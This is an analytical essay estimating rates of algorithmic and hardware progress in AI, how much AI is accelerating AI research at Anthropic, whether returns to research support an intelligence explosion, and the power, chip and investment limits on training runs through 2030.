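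This share is probably too high. Their comparison runs from Meta's Llama 2, which was well behind GPT-4, the best model of 2023, to GPT-4.5. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, frontier compute would have grown only about 13-fold in the 19 months between the two models. With that growth in compute, a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency accounts for about 44 per cent of the progress on a logarithmic scale, close to the share in the Rosetta Stone paper. Mertens and colleagues are more convincing on differences between developers. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, and efficiency varied 41-fold even between models from the same company, so the assumption of equal methods is badly wrong.

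The highest estimates measure a slightly different quantity, the fall in the compute needed to match a level of ability that somebody else has already reached. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute returned to the simplest method and drew a separate line for each level of ability. The median line fell 16-fold a year and a weighted average fell 60-fold. Followers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. For example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute, but the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

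Trends fitted to only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | — |
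| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2023–2024 | 3.4× | — |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher's median | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 16× | 2× to 200× |

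The last two intervals are 80 per cent ranges based on personal judgement, and Scher's overall guess is twentyfold. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text; post-training then turns it into an assistant or a problem solver. No estimate accounts well for post-training, because developers publish so little about its cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of two- to sixfold a year.

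### Falling prices for the same ability

Prices offer a separate check because they reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025, and compared models with similar scores. They priced whole benchmarks because newer models often cost less per token but write many more tokens. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

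Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run, so profit margins on them should be thin. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from better software. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was 3.2-fold. That calculation assumes that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year. With Epoch AI's more recent rate of 1.49, the software gain would be about 2.8-fold.

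These averages combine very different rates. Prices for the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while those for the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. The programming data cover only 19 models and are consistent with no progress.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that distillation is the main reason for the threefold fall. As the largest models improve, small models trained on their outputs pass thresholds that used to require a large model. If he is right, prices will keep falling only while developers keep building better large models. The cost of advancing the frontier has not fallen in the same way. *The Price of Progress* also reports that the typical cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. One run of the programming test cost thousands of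 dollars on some models.

### Experiments that undo past inventions

Observation can show that compute needs have fallen, but it can't show which inventions were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by undoing the inventions one at a time. They began with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapped a single component for an alternative, trained the model again, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the modern components gave these gains:

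- 1.87-fold from normalising the numbers inside the network before each step instead of after it
- 1.67-fold from a better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters during training
- 1.44-fold from a better way of telling the model where each token stands in the text
- 1.17-fold from a different activation function, the simple operation that each artificial neuron applies to its input
- under 1.05-fold from changing how the size of the adjustments shrinks during training

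Testing components one at a time exaggerates how much each contributed. When the team reverted four components at once, the older model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.55 times predicted from the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

The team also trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. At this tiny scale, it needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. Other studies suggest a further twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most threefold from better data. Together, these gains multiply to about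 76-fold. By contrast, the eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implied a total gain of 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing improvement appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The error above the floor fell as *C*^−0.093 for the Transformer and as *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM, where *C* is training compute. If two designs have the same exponent, one needs a constant multiple of the other's compute at every scale. With different exponents, the multiple changes. Setting the two errors equal gives

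LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute ∝ (Transformer compute)^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The exponent on the right is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Within the range of the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The improvements made to Transformers after 2017 hardly changed the exponent.

The benefit of another correction also grows with scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later a DeepMind team showed, with a model named Chinchilla, that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two approaches perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this loss from published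 scaling laws rather than measuring it in experiments.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains over an LSTM multiply out as follows:

352 (early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else tested or counted) ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, switching to the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of this gain. The total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000, and the paper suggests that better data, better tokenisers and many small inventions may explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold. That is about 1.3-fold a year, and less than the 32-fold improvement a doubling every two years produces in a decade.

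The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 is extrapolated more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the gap between the exponents were up to 25 per cent larger or smaller, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. The conclusion that large and small budgets benefit differently is therefore much more certain than the figure of 3,400.

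Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a developer kept training mixture-of-experts Transformers on growing budgets, its efficiency compared with an LSTM would appear to grow exponentially, by about 63 per cent a year, even though the method never changed. Its efficiency compared with an ordinary Transformer would stay at a constant twofold.

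If training compute stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates the effect using the first version of the Gundlach paper. With compute growing as it did, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the single switch to the Transformer.

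This is a problem for forecasts that treat hardware, spending and software as independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies their growth rates to get effective compute that rises about tenfold a year. The multiplication may be harmless when describing a period in which all three grew, but it is too optimistic as a forecast of what happens when spending levels off, because part of the software growth came from the spending. The middle form of the premise has the same weakness. If compute stalls, software progress is likely to slow as well, so software is a weaker fallback than the wording "hardware or software" suggests.

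Forethought adds that mixture-of-experts designs may also help more at larger scales. One study estimates their gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another at 20-fold at 10²⁰, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. Forethought also argues that large budgets make some inventions easier to find. For example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scales. Larger budgets might therefore expose methods whose value nobody can detect now, but we can infer little from past rates about how many of these exist.

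### What "algorithmic progress" lumps together

Byrnes argues that much of the confusion comes from giving one name to several kinds of work. He separates five:

- Better learning algorithms. Apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that these have improved efficiency about tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30 per cent a year.
- Methods that let a model handle long texts. He considers them very important but has no number for them.
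- Optimisation for particular hardware, such as keeping more of a chip busy. This takes constant work, but it has a ceiling, because no chip can be more than 100 per cent busy.
- Better data, including expert-written examples and distillation.
- Changes that make new things possible, such as training models to reason at length. A reduction in compute doesn't describe these well.

Gains from optimising software for hardware are easy to count twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60 per cent busy, then buys many more, and connecting them all reduces this to 40 per cent. Its engineers then restore it to 60. If the company records a 1.5-fold gain in software and an outside analyst counts all the new chips at 60 per cent, their combined figure includes the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that something like this inflated an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that software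 efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes does not find credible. Byrnes also says that he has no experience of training language models, and others have pointed out that Amodei may have meant only the current rate.

A public project gives his account a rough test. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, matched its performance for about $73 with his program nanochat. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes proposed this breakdown:

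6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600

These were guesses, but a later experiment produced results close to two of them. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han chose a representative public model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 data were web pages linked from the forum Reddit, while the 2025 data came from a far larger scrape that software had filtered for usefulness. The result supports Beren Millidge's earlier argument, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that most of the progress came from data.

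As in the Gundlach experiments, the gains did not multiply. Multiplying the two factors would give a 44-fold gain, but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

Data may matter less than this at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot when developers remove poor text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, and Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit their measure does not count. Most of their datasets are also drawn from the same archive of web pages, and selection can improve that text only so far.

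### Training-speed contests

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has to reach a fixed error on a fixed type of text using eight H100 chips, so improvements cannot come from more hardware or an easier target. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

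That is about 6.5-fold a year, but most of it came from applying ideas that already existed. METR classified every record by where its main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7 times faster, and ideas adapted from elsewhere made it 3 times faster. Ideas that originated in the contest made it only 1.6 times faster over the 22 months. The pace also dropped once contestants had applied what was already known. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July. Going from 3 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 14 months is a speedup of about 1.9-fold a year.

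Some of this speedup came from doing fewer calculations and some from wasting less of the chips' time. Whitfill estimates that training GPT-2 on fixed hardware became about 707 times faster between 2019 and 2026, and Hans Gundlach estimates that it became about 75 times cheaper. Their estimates of the reduction in calculation are much closer, at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, describes this as the rate for a fixed model size and fixed data.

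The contest's record lists only the attempts that worked, so it doesn't show how many failures each success took. In July, METR (2026) used it to roughly estimate that a further 1 per cent improvement would cost about $2,500 in human labour. At that price, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000, which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run, although each further 1 per cent would probably cost more. The contest doesn't show how many of its tricks would help a model a thousand times larger, but at least one did. Muon, an optimiser that a contestant introduced in the third record, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

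### Where observation and experiment disagree

In experiments and contests that keep training at a small, constant scale, software efficiency improves about 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. Data on released models suggest three- to tenfold. Part of the gap arises because some methods help more at larger scale. Compute and methods improved together for a decade, so statistics on released models can hardly separate the effect of a new method from the growing benefit of an old one. Experiments can separate them, but Patel and Han's largest runs used about fifty million times less compute than Grok 4.

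Experiments at that size also miss methods that work only on capable models, such as teaching models to reason by rewarding correct answers. A model that never answers correctly gets no rewards to learn from. Epoch AI has estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, though at a much higher cost per answer.

GPT-5 is the clearest evidence that software can advance without larger training runs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on post-training a smaller model. On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, released six months later, scored 2.65. At the average value of *k*, matching that gain through scale alone would take about 28 times as much training compute. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so OpenAI shifted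 some of the compute from training to use, but increased training compute can't explain the gain. Anson Ho thinks better data are a more likely explanation for this kind of progress than scale dependence.

The several-fold annual gains in software are therefore poor support for the strong form of the premise, because an unknown part of them depends on budgets that are also growing several-fold. The middle form requires much smaller gains. Byrnes's figure of 30 per cent a year for learning algorithms alone would make training about 14 times more efficient in a decade if it lasted. But that figure is a guess based on eight years of progress with one design, and it leaves out the switch to the Transformer, which contributed more than all the other inventions in the Gundlach experiments combined.

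## The research effort needed to sustain progress

Companies get better chips and better training methods by paying people to look for them, and they have paid for many more people every year. If each researcher achieves less than before, a steady rate of improvement can hide a steeply rising bill. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separated the two with a simple piece of accounting:

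growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The equation is true by definition, because it defines research productivity as growth divided by effort. But the assumption that research productivity stays constant, common in older models of economic growth, could be wrong. If productivity did stay constant, twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth rate.

### Moore's law as a test case

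Moore's law suits this accounting because transistor counts grew so regularly, by roughly 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. To measure effort, Bloom's team added up the research spending of companies such as Intel and Texas Instruments and their equipment suppliers, then divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. The result, the number of researchers the money could have hired, rose 18-fold. Since growth did not speed up, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level. It fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

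When the working paper appeared, The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) described this as an 18-fold fall in the economic value that each researcher generates. The figure measures only percentage growth in transistor density per unit of research effort. Density rose about three-million-fold over the 43 years, so in absolute terms the number of transistors that each unit of effort added to a chip rose by a factor of more than 150,000. Percentages are the right measure for the strong form of the premise, which is a claim about percentage growth.

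Density also leaves out the considerable work companies put into saving power and coordinating several processors on one chip. The spending figures also include research on products that have little to do with density, count the same discovery twice when rivals make it separately, and omit university laboratories. But these errors would have to be enormous to remove the trend. Even if half the spending in 2014 went on other things and none of it did in 1971, effort on density would still have risen ninefold and productivity would still have fallen by about 5 per cent a year.

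### The returns parameter

Thorstad uses falling research productivity as an argument against explosive growth, but a fall does not settle the matter. What counts is how fast productivity falls compared with how much progress the research produces. Economists express this with a returns parameter, *r*, which for software is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency and effort both grow exponentially,

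*r* = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expresses *r* as the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

The same ratio can be calculated for chips. The natural logarithm of density grew by 0.35 a year and that of research effort by 0.067, so *r* was about 5. Each doubling of effort accompanied about five doublings of density, even as research productivity fell 18-fold.

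With *r* that high, progress does not depend much on hiring more researchers. If chip companies had frozen their research effort in 2014 and *r* had stayed at 5, the growth rate would have halved after 15 years, and density would have risen about 37-fold in that time instead of 180-fold. The strong form of the premise would have failed, but the middle form would still have held.

Progress in AI software looks much more dependent on a growing workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines four estimates of efficiency gains, mainly in running models, into a growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. Two estimates put staff growth at leading laboratories at 0.85 and 0.88 a year, or about 2.3- to 2.4-fold. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an *r* of about 1.1. On these figures, efficiency would improve about 11-fold over the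 next decade if staff numbers froze, compared with roughly 10,000-fold if hiring and progress both continued at their current rates. Hiring can't continue at that pace for long, because ten years of it would multiply each laboratory's staff by more than 4,000.

### What happens if AI supplies the researchers

More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. In the simplest case, where these copies do all the research and nothing else limits it, doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. The next doubling needs more work than the last, since ideas are getting harder to find, but there are now twice as many researchers to do it. The time that each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is

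2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the last if *r* is 2, and about 35 per cent longer if *r* is 0.7. Good's intelligence explosion therefore requires an *r* above 1.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The Google DeepMind document calls a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues the most detailed one on software, and describes its evidence for accelerating growth as inconclusive. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that diminishing returns are probably not a barrier.

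Much of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast software improves. The table shows several of the rates from the previous section, each divided by the same growth in staff, 0.87 a year.

| Evidence on software | Gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and contests at a small, fixed scale | 1.3× to 1.9× | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pooled estimate above | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.2 |
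| 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 2.1 |

The dividing line is about 2.4-fold a year, which is in the middle of the evidence. If most of the measured progress came from growing budgets, AI researchers would probably face slowing growth unless they were also much better than the people they replace. The staff figures add to the uncertainty because they cover only a few years of a hiring boom and count new non-research staff at OpenAI, such as salespeople, as researchers.

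### How much AI now speeds up AI research

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Dario Amodei said in October 2025 that it wrote about 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, and the company has since reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This does not mean that they did eight times as much research, because models tend to write more lines than a person would for the same job, and people take on projects that they would not have thought worth coding by hand.

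Estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work vary widely. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI roughly doubled coding speed, after weighing two very different results. A METR study found that developers were only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, probably an underestimate because those who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic staff reported an average speed-up of fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions how much such a survey can show when Anthropic has not published what it asked or how long people spent answering.

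The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

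The published part of the case depends on a single measure, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

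Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined these two judgements for the AI Futures Project into an estimate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This matches 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4 per cent, so they brought forward their dates for superhuman AI researchers. They published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling. The 1.7 also depends on METR's guess of 80 per cent, so it can be no more reliable than that guess.

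Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks needed to estimate *r*. The index also has weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses and drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and they contain tasks with clear answers, on which AI improves fastest.

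Including unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

Caution is also warranted because AI progress has accelerated before with little help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and traced it to reasoning models. METR itself thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A new training method speeds up progress only for a time, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

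Anthropic's own estimates, like METR's, suggest a speed-up. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that document called it plausible that the overall factor did exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Some speed-up now seems well supported, but its size and how much of it AI caused are much less certain.

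### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train models to test it. If AI multiplied the number of ideas but the supply of chips stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used this point to calculate how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Her argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

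1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If each supplies half and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for other shares and for causes besides AI, and uses a range of two to three.
2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and combine by multiplication, the output of research rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four- to ninefold.
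3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, keeping up the pace takes perhaps a tenfold speed-up.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The match is weak support, since her figure could easily be off by a factor of two and the staff's figure has the same problems as the April survey. The third step is important for the premise in any case, because help from AI would have to keep growing beyond tenfold to keep progress at twice its old rate.

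The square root in Cotra's calculation assumes a particular answer to how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2× | No limit |
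| 2 | 4.3× | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, and even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would only double the output in the first row. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research, using data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop AI from speeding up its own development. When they instead assumed that useful experiments must be close to the size of the largest models, which keep growing, labour and compute were complements and compute remained a bottleneck. Both results are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had to construct much of their data on research compute and wages.

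The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether small experiments are good enough. The comparison of Transformers with LSTMs gives some support to each side. A test at one small size would have greatly understated the Transformer's advantage, but a series of tiny runs was enough to show that this advantage grew with scale.

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour were 0.5 and the two mattered equally, no amount of AI labour could make methods improve more than twice as fast, but Cotra's first step requires them to improve up to three times as fast. Either substitution is easier than that, the estimated speed-up is too high, or AI helps the laboratory get more information from each experiment, which has the same effect as buying more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further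 acceleration over the next year.

Counting compute as an input also raises the value of *r* needed for growth to accelerate. If labour and compute matter equally, and compute stays fixed while the AI workforce grows with software efficiency, only half of the research input benefits from the feedback, so *r* must exceed 2. The estimate of *r* also falls, because experiments had more compute every year as well as more staff. If research compute grew fivefold a year, as training compute did, the pooled estimate drops from 1.1 to about 0.7. On these assumptions, running more copies of the same AI researcher could not cause an explosion.

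Progress might depend on how good researchers are as well as how many there are. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let a laboratory run more copies of a system, from gains in capability, which let a system do what earlier ones could not. A researcher with better judgement about which experiments to run gets more from the same chips, and a count of researchers does not measure this. The document rates the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other inputs that could run short, including data, the compute needed to run the AI researchers, and human labour for tasks the machines still cannot do.

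### Intel as a self-improving system

Machines have long helped to improve machines. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that this should lower our expectations of an intelligence explosion. He supports this with a passage from a 2010 essay by the software engineer Ramez Naam, who describes how Intel used its own chips to design the next ones. Faster chips allowed more detailed simulations and let the design software take over more of the engineers' work, which led to faster chips again. In Naam's account, Intel's designers and computers together were already a superhuman intelligence that worked on improving itself, yet its growth slowed as it got larger.

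The example shows that a feedback loop is not enough for runaway growth. This loop was weak because companies still had to pay people for the work that computers could not do. With an *r* of about 5, chips would have improved at a sharply accelerating rate if they had supplied the research workforce in proportion to their power. But while density rose three-million-fold, the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured rose only 18-fold. Their measure also excludes the growing power of the engineers' computers. If that counted as effort, research productivity would have fallen by far more than a factor of 18.

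Intel's history is therefore evidence about partial automation. Vinding replies that full automation of software work would not change much either. If a million times as many agents wrote software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks, and further progress would again require growing the whole economy. This argument is persuasive for chips, since every new generation needs new factories. It is less persuasive for algorithms, because a better training method runs on the chips a company already owns, although testing the method still takes compute.

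Anthropic in 2026 still resembles Intel in the most important respect, because METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at the company saw "signs of life". Intel's feedback loop coincided with four decades in which transistor density grew at a constant rate while research costs rose. Anthropic's rate of progress, by contrast, has doubled within about a year if METR's estimate is roughly right.

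## Projections of money, chips, power and data

However much research speeds up, larger training runs still need money, factories to make the chips and power stations to run them. Forecasters estimate how much of each input one developer could obtain by a given year, convert each amount into the FLOP it could support, and take the smallest result as the limit on the size of a training run.

Epoch AI used this method in 2024, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated what four constraints would allow:

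| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | — | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the time a model needs to process one batch of training data. Chips can work on all the examples in a batch at once, but the batches have to follow one another. Beyond a certain size, larger batches stop helping, so extra chips cannot shorten a training run any further.

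Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train that model on 16,000 H100s, which could draw 27 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

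On the supply side, Epoch AI assumed that American data centres would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90, of which uses other than AI would take 60. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and devote four-fifths of its share to a single training run. That would give the run 8 gigawatts, just enough to power it.

Because any of the four inputs could fall short, the combined limit is lower than most of the separate ones. The central estimate for chips alone is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI drew random combinations of all the inputs, took the lowest resulting limit each time, and concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible. It expected power to run short first and chips next.

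### How the 2024 projection has held up

Training compute has grown faster than the trend Epoch AI tested. The largest training runs of mid-2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 used ten times as much a year later. At Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029.

Epoch AI's chip forecast was accurate. It expected annual production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and new chips to be 44 per cent faster each year. Together, these rates would increase the computing power sold 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Since 2024, it has grown 2.5-fold a year.

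Data centres are also roughly on schedule. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The 2024 study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100s, so a run of the same length using all of Colossus 2 could reach about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, thirty times Grok 4's total. Meta's Hyperion, which is already under construction, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for a run of 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the same conversion. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would require about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, so Hyperion alone would be enough to keep the trend going until early 2028.

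### Who pays

The 2024 study did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for such runs. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that growth could continue to the end of the decade, but named investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment, largely data centres and chips, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they indicated in January, and all the signs they have given suggest they will spend more in 2027.

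Their income is growing much more slowly. 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026) reports a Chinese broker's finding that spending, counting only cash, rose 108 per cent in a year while cash from operations rose 10.4 per cent. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion, and that in the third quarter it was negative at every company except Microsoft.

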